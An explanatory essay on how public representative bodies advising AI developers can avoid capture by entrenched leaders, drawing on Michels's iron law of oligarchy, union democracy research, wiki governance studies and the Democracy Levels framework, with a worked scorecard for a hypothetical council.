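# How representative bodies can speak for the public to AI developers without being taken over by a few

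## Why bodies that speak for the public can end up run by a few

Companies that train AI models (developers) also decide how those models behave. OpenAI sets out its decisions in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a similar document that it calls a constitution. Much of what these behaviour documents cover is uncontroversial, but they also have to address questions on which people disagree bitterly, such as whether a model should offer an opinion when a user asks about abortion. The answer the developer writes applies to everyone who uses the model.

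Many people think the public should help write those answers. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, several groups of researchers have proposed that technical judgment alone cannot make such a document democratically legitimate, and that a representative public must deliberate on it. Just inviting comments has not worked well so far. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how the governments of Australia, Colombia and the United States asked citizens about the risks of AI. None of the three made a special effort to reach a diverse range of people, and the paper found no constructive dialogue between citizens and policymakers.

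People propose a representative body, a group that speaks for a larger group whose members cannot all take part. The larger group is the body's constituency, and the body should answer to it. Some of the proposals are very ambitious. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. The paper argues that the assembly should be independent because safety evaluators who are engaged by the companies, and who apply risk thresholds the companies wrote, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

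The proposals differ most in who picks the members and who can hold them accountable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) defines a party as accountable when a forum can question it, judge it, and then reward or punish it. By this definition, a council is not accountable to an audience that only receives its reports. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of body, though individual bodies vary.

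| Kind of body | Who usually chooses its members | Whom the members answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey | A polling company, which samples the public | Nobody; respondents reply once and leave |
| One-off citizens' assembly | A lottery that the organisers run | Nobody after the last session; the organisers answer to whoever commissioned them |
| Standing council | The developer or the council's founders | Whoever decides on reappointment |
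| Oversight board | The developer at first, often the sitting board later | One another, and whoever pays for the board |
| Trust | The founder at first, then often the sitting trustees | A court, if someone with the legal right to do so brings a case |
| Membership organisation | The members, by election | The members, who can vote their leaders out |

The last row is the only one in which the constituency itself can remove anybody. Surveys and one-off assemblies avoid the problem in a different way, because their participants leave before they can become entrenched. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI, approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, and then disbanded. But being short-lived also limits these methods. *Citizens' Assemblies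 in AI Governance* (Frazier 2026) notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge a particular proposal. An assembly that has disbanded cannot object when a developer rewrites the rules a year later.

A representative body must last for years to keep track of a developer's decisions, and over that time it can become an oligarchy, controlled by a small, lasting group that the members cannot in practice remove or redirect. Labour unions are among the best-studied organisations with this problem, and most of the research on oligarchy in unions goes back to a book about socialist parties.

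### Michels's argument

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), which describes the party as the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members. The party wanted to democratise the German state and claimed to run itself democratically. But Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a small group of officials ran it, much as small groups ran the conservative parties it denounced.

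Michels's *Oligarchy* (1970), a posthumous reprint of the book's main passages, starts from the claim that one worker alone can do nothing against an employer. Workers therefore have to organise, and their strength lies in their numbers. But a large group cannot govern itself by discussion. It is hard to find room for a thousand members to assemble regularly, and impossible for ten thousand. In 1911 no speaker could have made himself heard by that many people. Michels thought that even if communications improved, so many people still could not meet as often as the business required.

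The members therefore appoint delegates, and at first they control them closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member. Many early English unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot. These customs faded as the work became harder and delegates needed to speak well and know a lot. Organisations began to train people for the job, and the German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students whom Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 were already experienced in the labour movement, 49 got posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Michels thought such schools were beginning to create a separate caste.

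Once officials work full-time on a salary, supervision by the members becomes a formality. Members have jobs of their own and read summary reports, while committees settle the important questions in private. The officials also learn things that nobody else knows, which makes them hard to replace. Michels considered this indispensability the leader's main source of power. His example was from May 1906, when 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats because they disagreed with the party's rank and file about a general strike. All but three won their seats back, and this apparent act of democratic deference left them in a stronger position than before.

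Leaders also protect one another. In several German towns they took turns nominating each other as delegates to the party congress, and the local members rarely noticed. When a Young Socialist movement sprang up outside their control, the party and union leaders took charge of it through a committee with four seats each for the party executive, the unions and the young socialists, so the young socialists could never win a vote on their own. Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His claim, known as the iron law of oligarchy, is that every large organisation, however democratic its rules, comes under the control of a few.

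According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, the leaders he described often believe in democracy but act against it because the organisation's needs push them to. The entry also counts ten different things he called oligarchy, including the mere existence of leaders, a paid staff, centralised authority, and the absorption of opponents into the leadership, so the label explains very little. Drochon (2020), in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, traces part of the trouble to Michels's idea of democracy, which was direct rule by the members. Every representative body fails by that standard, so it gives no basis for comparing designs. Drochon also reports a concern that Michels may have thought members more docile than they were in the big industrial cities, because his own party branch was in Marburg, where the many printing workers tended to defer to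 university men like him.

The iron law also has known exceptions. The most famous is the American printers' union, which Lipset (1988) studied and from which he concluded that the law "was not made of iron". Michels ended by asking how much democracy is achievable at a given moment, which is the more useful question for anyone who has to set up a body and make it work.

### Four mechanisms

*Union Democracy* (Strauss, 1991) surveys research on mainly American, British and Australian unions. Strauss takes four reasons for pessimism from this tradition: leaders' expertise, their control of communications, their estrangement from members, and members' apathy. He accepts that all four are real problems but denies that they make oligarchy inevitable. Each has a counterpart in a body that advises an AI developer.

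Running a union takes expertise that ordinary members lack, so they can't deal with technical questions themselves or judge how well their officers are dealing with them. Suppose a council of twenty has to recommend how a model should answer questions about vaccines. One member, who used to work in model training, tells the others that the strict wording they favour would make the model refuse harmless medical questions too. She may well be right, but the other nineteen cannot check, and on the next question they will probably look to her before they vote. Tolbert and Hiatt point out in *On Organizations and Oligarchies* that inside knowledge also accumulates with time in office, so the longer leaders stay, the more an organization loses by replacing them.

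Leaders can also control who hears what. Strauss writes that most union newspapers give dissenters no space, and that the staff who talk to the members usually owe their jobs to the top officers. Those officers and their staff can campaign for re-election almost full-time. In an AI body, the same power may come from controlling a mailing list. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies and global public deliberation on AI, asks supporters to sign up through a form, and an organisation called Connected by Data handles their details as interim secretariat. Someone has to keep the list, and the form includes a warning that a new host may take it over, but a supporter who thought the secretariat was steering the campaign wrongly would have no obvious way to reach the others.

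Representatives can also become estranged from the people they speak for, though this happens more slowly. Union leaders who settle into office adopt a different lifestyle and different values, and they become more sympathetic to management and less patient with troublemakers. A bus driver who joins a paid standing council on AI behaviour might, by her fourth year, have given up driving and know the developer's policy staff by their first names. When an angry user writes in, her first thought might be that the user does not understand how hard the trade-offs are. Nobody has bribed her, and she may be right about the trade-offs, but the people she speaks for would no longer recognise her as one of them.

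Apathy makes the other three worse, because leaders whom nobody watches have little to fear. Around 1950, 2 to 6 per cent of members attended meetings at most American manufacturing locals (union branches). Polling suggests similar apathy about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI development, but voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a political opponent of the AI industry. That is a reason for caution about the support for the public deciding, but it makes the low ranking more believable, since a campaigner on AI is unlikely to have wanted it.

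Low attendance does not always leave a few people in control, though. Strauss describes a composite union local of 3,000 factory workers, drawn from cases he had studied, in which about 3 per cent attend an ordinary meeting, yet the officers often lose elections. The members see each other every day and can tell whether their officers are any good. Whether a body's constituents can judge their representatives matters more than how many attend meetings.

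### Entrenchment and the shift of aims

Michels's law contains two claims, and one can hold without the other. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, call them the "structural" and "goal transformation" components. The structural claim is that a small, stable group comes to monopolise the positions of authority. The goal transformation claim is that these leaders acquire interests of their own, above all in keeping the organisation alive, and that its aims then shift towards those interests and away from what the members want.

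When officials put an organisation's survival ahead of its purpose, the usual reason is that they depend on it for a living. An official who would face financial ruin on losing his post has a strong reason to avoid anything that might bring the organisation down, including things the organisation exists to do. Tolbert and Hiatt cite the March of Dimes, an American charity whose volunteers had raised money for polio research since the 1930s. By the time a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the charity had full-time administrators and long-term contracts for its premises. Instead of closing down, it took up birth defects, a much broader cause and one far less likely to run out. The change was arguably good for the world, but it also shows that an organisation can take on a new purpose because its staff need it to keep going.

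Leaders can become entrenched without any such shift in aims. People used to say that Jimmy Hoffa, the head of the Teamsters union, thought like a Teamster and so had no need of democratic formalities. Strauss wonders whether he also thought like the members in the other occupations his union had taken in. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, raised a related objection in a 1910 letter, which Drochon discusses. Michels saw the German party's retreat from revolution to better living conditions as a betrayal of the workers, but he had assumed that the workers were revolutionaries. If most of them wanted better living conditions, their entrenched leaders were giving them what they asked for. Showing that a body's aims have drifted from its constituency's wishes therefore requires first finding out what those wishes are.

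Shaw and Hill tested both claims on 683 large wikis, websites that volunteers write together, using complete records from 2004 to April 2010. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds were 19% lower for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors. The existing administrators did more of the administrative work and deleted more of experienced users' contributions. The first two results are good evidence of entrenchment. The deletions are weaker evidence of a shift in aims, since an administrator may have sound reasons for removing a contribution. These communities did not need to fit in a meeting hall and had relatively little formal bureaucracy, so some of the causes that Michels thought important were absent or weak, yet the pattern still appeared on average. Moving a representative body online will not by itself protect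 it. Some of the wikis stayed noticeably more democratic than others, and the study does not explain why.

Entrenchment on an AI council would mean, for example, the same five people chairing every working group for a decade. A shift in the council's aims would be harder to see. According to Michels, Europe's socialist parties failed to oppose the First World War, against their own doctrine, because their existence depended on the national state. A council that gets its money and information from a developer depends on that developer in much the same way, and its leaders could learn to avoid any recommendation that might lead the developer to withdraw its support.

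### Why unions are useful evidence

Bodies that speak for the public to AI developers are too new to have a record of this kind, but unions have a long one. Scholars have studied how unions govern themselves since Sidney and Beatrice Webb's work in Britain more than a century ago, and have mostly asked the same question. *Roberto Michels and the Study of Political Parties* (1971) observed that most recent studies of how parties, unions and pressure groups govern themselves started from Michels's book. Researchers can also compare results across many unions, in several countries, with different rules. For example, American unions mostly elect their presidents at conventions, while British unions mostly ballot their members.

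Designers of a body that represents the public to AI developers can learn from the experience of unions, where much of what matters can be counted. Unions hold elections, and incumbents sometimes lose. Strauss lists the American Mineworkers, the Musicians and the Screen Actors among the unions whose sitting leaders had recently been defeated, but notes that such defeats are rare. The law in the United States, Britain and Australia protects members' rights to vote, stand for office and speak, to varying degrees. Legislators have occasionally changed the rules for a whole country, as when conservative governments in Britain and Australia required postal ballots for electing top officers. Both supporters and opponents expected that reform to have a large effect, but it changed little.

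An AI council would also be in a similar situation to a union. A union stands between a large, scattered group of people and a company that is stronger than any of them, and its leaders spend their days talking to that company, as the council's leaders would. The evidence on unions has gaps, though. Strauss found very little analytical research in English on unions outside the English-speaking countries, and he complained in 1991 that the attendance figures were already forty years old.

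### Where the comparison is weak

Union members' dues, shared workplace and ability to strike each restrain union leaders in a different way, but the public as a body has none of the three.

An organisation funded by dues depends on its members, and an unhappy member can sometimes leave and stop paying, though union-shop rules limit this by making membership a condition of the job. A body that speaks for the public to a developer will most likely be funded by the developer, a government or a foundation, so the people it represents will have no money to withhold.

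The 3,000 factory workers were able to throw out their officers because they shared a workplace. Strauss contrasts them with a local of 10,000 mostly unskilled service workers, who are employed by many small firms across a wide area and hardly know one another. Their manager wins re-election unopposed every four years, and the local's "mass meetings" ratify decisions but never choose between alternatives. The users of an AI model are far more scattered than these service workers, and most will never knowingly meet a member of the council that speaks for them.

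A strike puts pressure on the employer, but it also tests the union leader's support, because he needs the members to walk out when he calls it. Even the unbeatable manager of the service workers' local puts effort into recruiting active members, because his paid staff cannot police all the contracts alone. An advisory council, by contrast, can write its report without the public's help. Its leaders may want the public's good opinion, but their daily work does not depend on it.

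Unions and bodies that speak for the public both face pressures towards oligarchy, but the public lacks several of the things that hold those pressures back in unions. A rule that failed to keep union leaders in check will therefore probably fail in an AI body too, and even one that succeeded may not work there if it depended on members sharing a workplace or being able to strike.

The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. *Michels, Robert* notes that many of the causes of oligarchy are especially strong in working-class organisations, where leaders who had risen to a middle-class life found it very hard to return to the factory, and members had little schooling or access to information. A schoolteacher on an AI council can return to teaching, so she has less reason to hold on to her seat unless she depends on the council for her living.

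## Tests that show whether a body is becoming an oligarchy

Anyone setting up a representative body should decide what would count as failure before choosing the rules, because entrenched leaders can nearly always point to some apparent sign of health, such as a fair rulebook or satisfied members. Strauss collected five tests that researchers had used to judge whether a union is democratic. Each can mislead, and two of them can give opposite results for the same union.

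### Strauss's five tests

The simplest test is whether the constitution provides for regular elections, lets any member stand, and lets members say what they think. Someone judging an AI council could check most of this by reading its charter. But most unions pass this test, so passing it means little. Strauss compares these rights to a safety valve, which in theory lets members throw their leaders out if things get bad enough but often sticks. In some unions that pass, members vote in a coercive atmosphere, meetings happen at times and places most members can't make, and dissenters get worse jobs. The rulebook may also contain clauses that make it harder to oppose the leaders. Some unions make staff take unpaid leave to run for office while the incumbents keep drawing a union salary. Others ban "conduct unbecoming a union member", which leaders can interpret however they like.

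Strauss puts most weight on a different test: whether members can oppose and replace their leaders without serious loss to themselves. He calls this low-cost opposition. Members should be able to criticise the leadership or run against it without fear of reprisal, and a challenger needs a reasonable chance of reaching the voters. On an AI council, one could check whether the last few people who publicly opposed the chair kept their committee posts and stipends, and whether a challenger can email the constituency without staff approval. By this standard, an uncontested election is not in itself a bad sign. However, what members stand to lose by opposing the leadership is partly subjective and leaves few records. If nobody has opposed the chair for four years, there are no reprisals to count, whether members are contented or afraid. Confidential interviews with people who considered standing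 but decided against it would probably reveal more than interviews with candidates.

Most of the recent studies that Strauss reviewed measured behaviour instead: how many elections were contested, how close they were, how often incumbents lost, and how many members voted or came to meetings. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. An unopposed leader may be feared or well liked, and the longshore union's rarely opposed president could have been either. High turnover may also mean that leaders were not listening. If officers normally give way to informal pressure, members need to vote them out only when that pressure fails.

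Leaders can also manage the turnover. Strauss describes a common practice in which a union president retires in mid-term and the executive board appoints a successor, who then runs for election with an incumbent's advantages. Someone who only counted new presidents would think the succession was healthy. Rivalry among leaders can be just as misleading. For 20 years the board of the American Auto Workers split over whom to recommend as the next president, but each time it then united behind one candidate, whom the convention approved almost automatically.

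Responsiveness to members' wishes is closer to what most people want from a representative. Researchers have studied it by watching officers deal with members, interviewing officers about how they handle requests, and asking members how much say they feel they have. An AI council could ask a random sample of its constituents the questions it votes on and compare their answers with its votes. Asking only the leaders what members want would not be enough, because union officers often misjudge this, especially in undemocratic unions.

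Strauss notes that a union could pass this test without ever holding an election if its officers relied on opinion surveys. By the same reasoning, a developer that polled its users carefully could pass without a council. The test measures whether leaders agree with the members now, not what the members could do if the leaders changed their minds. Leaders can also make members feel that they have a say. The manager of the service workers' local never faces an opponent, but he draws members in through meetings and civil rights activities. Strauss borrows the phrase "popular bossdom" to describe his style of rule.

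The remaining test is whether women and minorities can reach office, measured by comparing their share of the seats with their share of the constituency. The printers' union, famous for its two competing parties, passed the other tests but failed this one. The result depends on which groups are counted. In the British Engineering union, craftsmen were a quarter of the members but held 88 per cent of the officer positions, which a count by sex and ethnicity could have missed. An AI council could be balanced by sex, age and region and still consist almost wholly of university graduates. Leaders who control appointments can also improve the figures by choosing people who will owe them their seats.

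Some of the conflict between the test results comes from how similar the members are. When members have similar jobs and interests, their officers understand them better, but they have less to contest in elections, so the union does well on responsiveness and badly on contested seats. More varied members produce more competition, up to a point. Beyond that point, the groups have too little in common to disagree about anything, and competition falls again. A council for the general public may well be past that point, so a lack of contested seats there could mean that its constituents have no shared issues, rather than that they are afraid or content.

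### Growth and entrenchment in 683 wikis

Strauss's behavioural test works best for bodies that hold regular elections. Shaw and Hill measured entrenchment from an organisation's routine records, which bodies without elections also keep. They started with 76,473 wikis hosted by Wikia, with a median of six contributors. They kept the top 1 per cent by number of contributors, dropped those with corrupted data, and divided the history of the remaining 683 into weeks, for a total of 146,858 observations.

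They measured entrenchment in two ways. The first was whether a wiki appointed a new administrator in a given week, which happened in only 2 per cent of weeks. Administrators can delete pages, lock them and block users. A wiki can have as many administrators as it likes at no cost, so there is no technical reason for the group to stay small. The second was the share of edits to "project" pages, where contributors discuss and write the wiki's rules, that administrators made. Ordinary users can usually edit these pages too.

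To detect a shift in aims, they counted how often administrators completely undid the work of experienced contributors, defined as people with at least five surviving edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone. Counting only this group excluded most spam and vandalism, leaving mostly disagreements about what the wiki should contain.

The statistical models adjusted for each wiki's age, its number of pages and administrators, and how busy it was that week. The odds of a wiki gaining a new administrator fell by 19% each time its number of contributors multiplied by about 2.7. If a wiki grew from 100 to 800 contributors and nothing else changed, the odds would fall by about 35%.

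The other two effects are much smaller. For the same 2.7-fold growth, the published coefficients imply that administrators made roughly 2.5% more edits to project pages and undid roughly 4.6% more of experienced users' contributions. The article's text gives far larger effects, 3% and 5% for every 1% rise in contributors, but these do not match its coefficients of 0.025 and 0.045. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that in a typical wiki the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week, and that its users might not notice a slide into oligarchy.

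The evidence for entrenchment held up under further checks, with similar results for the largest 300 wikis and the largest 100. As wikis grew, non-administrators' share of edits to project pages did not rise, and slightly fewer people edited those pages. Seattle Wiki, the article's example, added no administrators after late 2005, although new contributors kept arriving until the data ended in 2010. But its administrators undid experienced users' work less often over time, so a wiki can have an entrenched leadership without growing conflict over its content.

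The study was not an experiment, so it cannot show that growth causes oligarchy. It also measures a wiki's size by counting everyone who ever contributed from a registered account, including those who left years ago. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Is English Wikipedia's 'rise and decline' typical?*, examined 769 large Wikia wikis and found that the average one grows, levels off and then declines. A wiki with many past contributors may therefore be shrinking and not need new administrators. Adjusting for weekly activity removes some of this problem but perhaps not all. Shaw and Hill also did not ask contributors what they wanted or record whether contributors could remove an administrator, so their study does not test how responsive administrators were or how easily contributors could oppose them.

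Other research on wikis is mixed. Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. The 2018 study did not repeat the three tests of oligarchy, but it found that administrators and other users undid more of newcomers' work over time, and that fewer newcomers stayed. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015) followed the site's norms over fifteen years and found that the early ones persisted and sometimes grew stronger. It concluded that this fits both the iron law and accounts in which power gradually spreads out.

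Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, later studied why some wikis stay democratic by comparing two similar Wikipedias, the Croatian and Serbian editions. They interviewed people who knew the two editions. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. The Serbian edition faced similar threats but largely avoided capture.

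The Serbian and Croatian editions had differed from early on. One of the Serbian edition's founders said that anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months gained the power to appoint others. In the Croatian edition, one person was for a time practically the only active user who could appoint administrators. Its leaders settled matters in private chat groups and then presented a united position in public. They also commonly used fake accounts to rig administrator elections, which would have made turnout figures worthless.

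As late as June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one. The Serbian page had a procedure and also set voting requirements that made fake accounts harder to use. Written rules are therefore worth checking. A good rule may go unused, but the lack of any way to remove a leader is itself a warning. The comparison covers only two cases and relies on participants' memories. Serbian also has more speakers to draw editors from (about 7.3 million against 4.9 million), so the rules may not explain the whole difference between the two editions.

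### What the Democracy Levels framework measures

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for AI governance with six "Democracy Levels", modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Its running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

At level 0, the developer writes the rules alone. At level 1, it asks a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, for recommendations and interprets them as it sees fit. It also decides when to ask and what to ask. At level 2, the assembly writes rules that are ready to use, and the developer must adopt them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. At level 3, the developer loses that veto, and the assembly's decisions bind it as long as they are feasible, legal and within the assembly's remit.

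At level 3, the developer can still choose never to call an assembly. At level 4, it gives up that choice by committing to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model. At level 5, a system of several bodies that check one another, rather than the developer, decides when and how such processes happen.

A developer can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI is arguably at level 1. In that project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. They put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its binding rulings on individual posts and at level 1 for its advice on general policy. They add that the board was not designed to be democratically representative.

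The Oversight Board's split rating shows that the levels measure how much power the developer hands over, not whether the people who receive it answer to anyone. A board that picked its own successors could reach level 4, while an elected council whose constituents could recall any member would stay at level 1 if the developer merely took note of its reports.

Ovadya and colleagues know that the levels are not enough, so they add a "system card" with questions about whether decisions represent the constituency, whether participants are well informed, and whether anyone could manipulate the process. The questions under its accountability heading are mainly about whether outside watchdogs are strong enough to hold the developer to its promises, and none are about whether constituents can remove their representatives.

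That omission makes sense for assemblies chosen by lottery, which supply most of the framework's examples, because their members leave when the assembly ends. It matters much more at level 5, because somebody has to keep deciding how and when the assemblies meet, and those people can become entrenched. The card's questions on representation and manipulation might reveal some of the damage, but only after it had begun to affect decisions.

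*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a scheme for grading AI governance, comes closer by scoring accountability to an outside forum separately from legitimacy. But the forum only has to be independent, so it could be a regulator, and the constituency might still have no power over its representatives. Someone judging a council could use the Democracy Levels to measure the council's power over the developer, but would need Strauss's tests, or something like them, to measure the constituency's power over the council.

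### A worked scorecard

Suppose a developer sets up a council of 24 people to write the rules for how its model discusses politics. Sixty thousand registered users form the constituency and elect eight members each year for three-year terms. The developer must adopt the council's rules unless it vetoes them on published grounds. Every year the council votes on 50 items, and a polling company asks a random sample of the constituency the same questions.

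| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats with more than one candidate, of 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Incumbents defeated | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vacancies the council filled by appointment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Agenda items from outside the staff, of 50 | 30 | 26 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Council votes that matched the survey majority, of 50 | 30 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 40 |

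The charter guarantees yearly elections and lets anyone in the constituency stand for a seat and criticise the council. Women hold half the seats, and ethnic minorities hold seats in proportion to their share of the constituency. Sixty per cent of the constituency never went to university, but only three council members did not go. At the end of year 1, the council's director, who runs the staff, proposed that the staff screen all agenda suggestions. Fifteen members voted in favour and nine against. The director then gave paid working-group posts to 14 members, of whom 12 had supported the plan and two had opposed it.

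| Test | Main evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | Yearly elections, open candidacy, free criticism | Pass |
| Cost of opposing | Paid posts for 12 of 15 supporters and 2 of 9 opponents | Probable fail |
| Observed behaviour | Two contested seats in year 5, and no defeats for two years | Fail |
| Responsiveness | Agreement with the survey up from 60% to 80% | Pass |
| Access | Balanced by sex and ethnicity, but 3 non-graduates out of 24 | Pass on women and minorities, fail on education |

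The tests of behaviour and responsiveness give the most sharply conflicting results. The council agreed with the survey more often in year 5 than in year 1, but it had not become more responsive on items from either staff or outsiders. In year 1, it matched the survey on 18 of the 20 staff items and 12 of the 30 outside items. In year 5, it matched the survey on 36 of 40 staff items and 4 of 10 outside items. The rates were 90% for staff items and 40% for outside items in both years. The director could cite the higher overall score to argue that nobody bothers to stand any more because the council now does what people want, but the score rose because the subjects on which the council disagreed with its constituency had mostly disappeared from the agenda.

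Appointments make the behavioural figures look better than they are. Nine people were appointed to the council between elections, so a count of new members alone would show plenty of turnover. A five-year average would also hide the decline in contested seats. Over that period, 23 of the 40 seats were contested, but the number fell from seven in the first year to two in the last.

The paid posts are the best evidence on whether members lose out by opposing the director. If she had drawn the 14 names at random from the 24 members, the nine opponents of her plan would have received about five posts on average, and there would have been less than a 1% chance of their receiving two or fewer. This does not prove that she punished anyone, because some of the nine may have turned a post down, and it would be worth asking them whether they did. Whatever her reasons, members can see who got the paid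 work, and that may discourage them from opposing her next proposal.

The Democracy Levels scale would have shown no change in the council, which was at level 2 in both year 1 and year 5 because the developer never changed the terms of its veto.

Having only two contested seats could also have meant that people were satisfied. That would have been the most likely explanation if agreement on outside items had risen from 40% to 80%, the constituency had kept proposing most of the agenda, and opponents had received their share of the paid posts.

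## Deciding whom the body represents

The council in the worked example answered to 60,000 registered users because its founders had chosen them as its constituency. Choosing a different group would have changed who could vote, who could stand for election and who would notice when the council went wrong.

### Five possible constituencies

The residents of a country are the most familiar choice. Census figures describe them, so organisers can balance a random sample and outsiders can check the result. A national body can also ask a parliament to give its recommendations legal force. But developers release the same model in many countries, and a body of Americans has no standing to speak for Brazilians. Most residents of a large country are also strangers to one another, and AI is seldom among their main concerns.

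A body for the whole world, like the global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose, would represent people everywhere the model is used, but it would be the hardest to hold to account. Nobody keeps a list of the world's population, so organisers would have to recruit through governments, polling companies or local partners, any of which can skew who turns up. Some members would come from countries that jail people for political speech. A member from Lagos would have no practical way to learn what other Nigerians thought of her votes, and they would have no practical way to replace her.

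A model's users are much easier to reach, because the developer can message them all at once. They know the product, and they can leave for a rival, which gives them a little of the leverage that union members get from paying dues. However, the developer holds the list of users, and many people affected by a model never use it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a channel through which people could report harm from AI systems after release. They note that each system has its own "affected population", which may include a user's relatives or loan applicants. But their description of a real project on an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments lists only the healthcare workers who use it as the affected population. A council elected by those users would consist of clinicians, although a mistake in the notes could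 harm the patient.

A body for the people affected by one use of AI avoids that problem. Its members have a lot at stake, and they know things that engineers don't. But a developer would need many such bodies, and none of them would be the right one to decide whether a model should give an opinion on abortion. It is also hard to say who is affected, as David Robinson, who researches the governance of algorithms, pointed out in a talk at Data & Society, an independent research institute. If patients are invited to speak, for example, those who can attend a meeting on a Tuesday evening are probably the better-off ones. Robinson suggests starting with a few people who are clearly involved, asking them who else might have something to say, and continuing that way.

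The remaining option is to build on organisations that people have already joined, such as unions, patients' groups and churches. Their members meet, and often pay dues and hold elections. Actors and writers have used their unions to bargain over AI. But people who belong to no such organisation get no voice, and a body made up of these organisations' leaders inherits any oligarchy within them.

### Five union locals

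The union evidence is relevant to this choice because unions also differ in how well their members know one another. Strauss compares five semi-fictional locals, each closely resembling ones he had studied. They include the factory workers who often vote out their officers and the service workers whose manager never faces an opponent.

| Local | Members | How well members know each other | How it runs |
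|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals in one office | 90 | Very well | Almost half the members sit on a committee, and officers have little power |
| Construction workers | 700 | Well, although their jobs are scattered | One paid agent negotiates, handles grievances and hands out work |
| Workers in one factory | 3,000 | Fairly well | Factions fight frequent elections |
| Service workers at many small firms | 10,000 | Hardly at all | The manager appoints the staff and controls the elected committee |
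| British or Australian branch covering a city or state | 15,000 | Only within each workplace | A committee of 30, mostly unpaid, often disagrees with the leaders |

The professionals and the construction workers each form what Strauss calls an occupational community. People in the same line of work know each other, talk and socialise, so they can judge their leaders and organise against them. The factory has a weaker community. Such communities tend to produce an activist core, a small group of volunteers who come to meetings and do much of the union's work. They watch the leaders, pass news between them and the other members, and can supply rival candidates if the leaders stop listening. Most members therefore don't need to attend meetings, as long as they know some of these volunteers.

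The service workers' local also has a core of activists, but its manager recruited them as he tried to find a steward for every workplace. Strauss describes this local as "popular bossdom", a phrase from H. A. Turner's 1962 study of English cotton unions. The local is democratic in form, but the activists depend on the manager for their position and hardly know each other except through him.

A council for the general public could easily end up the same way. Suppose its director appoints a volunteer "ambassador" in each of 50 cities to run discussion evenings. The evenings might be lively and well attended, and the director might sincerely want to know what people think. But if the ambassador in Leeds thought the director was ignoring the results, she would have to ask the director's office for the other 49 ambassadors' email addresses before she could raise the problem with them.

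Locals whose members know each other aren't always democratic. The construction workers' agent can send his opponents to the worst jobs or to none, and Strauss reports that some locals of this kind are quite autocratic. A large membership also doesn't always lead to control by a boss. The branch of 15,000 is the biggest of the five, and only a handful of its members attend the annual meeting, yet its committee rarely approves the leaders' proposals without question. Strauss suggests that this is partly because each district elects its own committee members, who therefore have supporters the leaders don't control. He also mentions that the branch's members have higher-status jobs and bargain vigorously in their own workplaces, which may also help explain it.

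These locals are composites, so they can only illustrate the argument. Strauss cites one statistical study that supports it, in which John Anderson (1978) found that the more separate bargaining units a local represented, the fewer members came to meetings and the less close its elections were.

How a union divides a large membership also matters. The Australian Amalgamated Metal Workers Union used to assign members to branches by home address, wherever they worked, and each branch met one evening a month. The average branch had 2,000 members, and the average attendance was six. Members saw their workmates every day, and the union had recently switched to workplace branches when Strauss wrote. Grouping by address may not explain all of the low attendance, because evening meetings are inconvenient for many people. But anyone planning to divide a constituency by region, as electoral maps do,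 should consider whether neighbours have anything to say to each other about AI, since nurses whose hospitals use the same AI tool probably have more.

### How much constituents should have in common

A small constituency of very similar people is best for familiarity, but it may have nothing to hold an election about, while a very mixed one may have no shared issues to campaign on. In 1977 an opposition group in the American Steelworkers union campaigned mostly on issues that mattered in basic steel, and won little support from the majority of members, who worked elsewhere. The American Auto Workers had a similar problem after they began to organise university clerical staff, because their conventions kept debating the three big car companies.

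A council might decide how an AI tutor should help with homework. If only mathematics teachers can vote, they may all want the tutor to give hints and never full answers, and the first chair could stay for years. If parents and pupils can vote too, there will be an argument, and it will probably divide each group, since some parents will prefer full answers so that their children finish by bedtime. This division is healthy if Strauss is right that the most effective factions cut across occupational and ethnic lines. If the same council also covers crop advice for farmers and scan-reading for radiologists, most of its constituents will have no opinion on most of its votes, and the staff will end up deciding.

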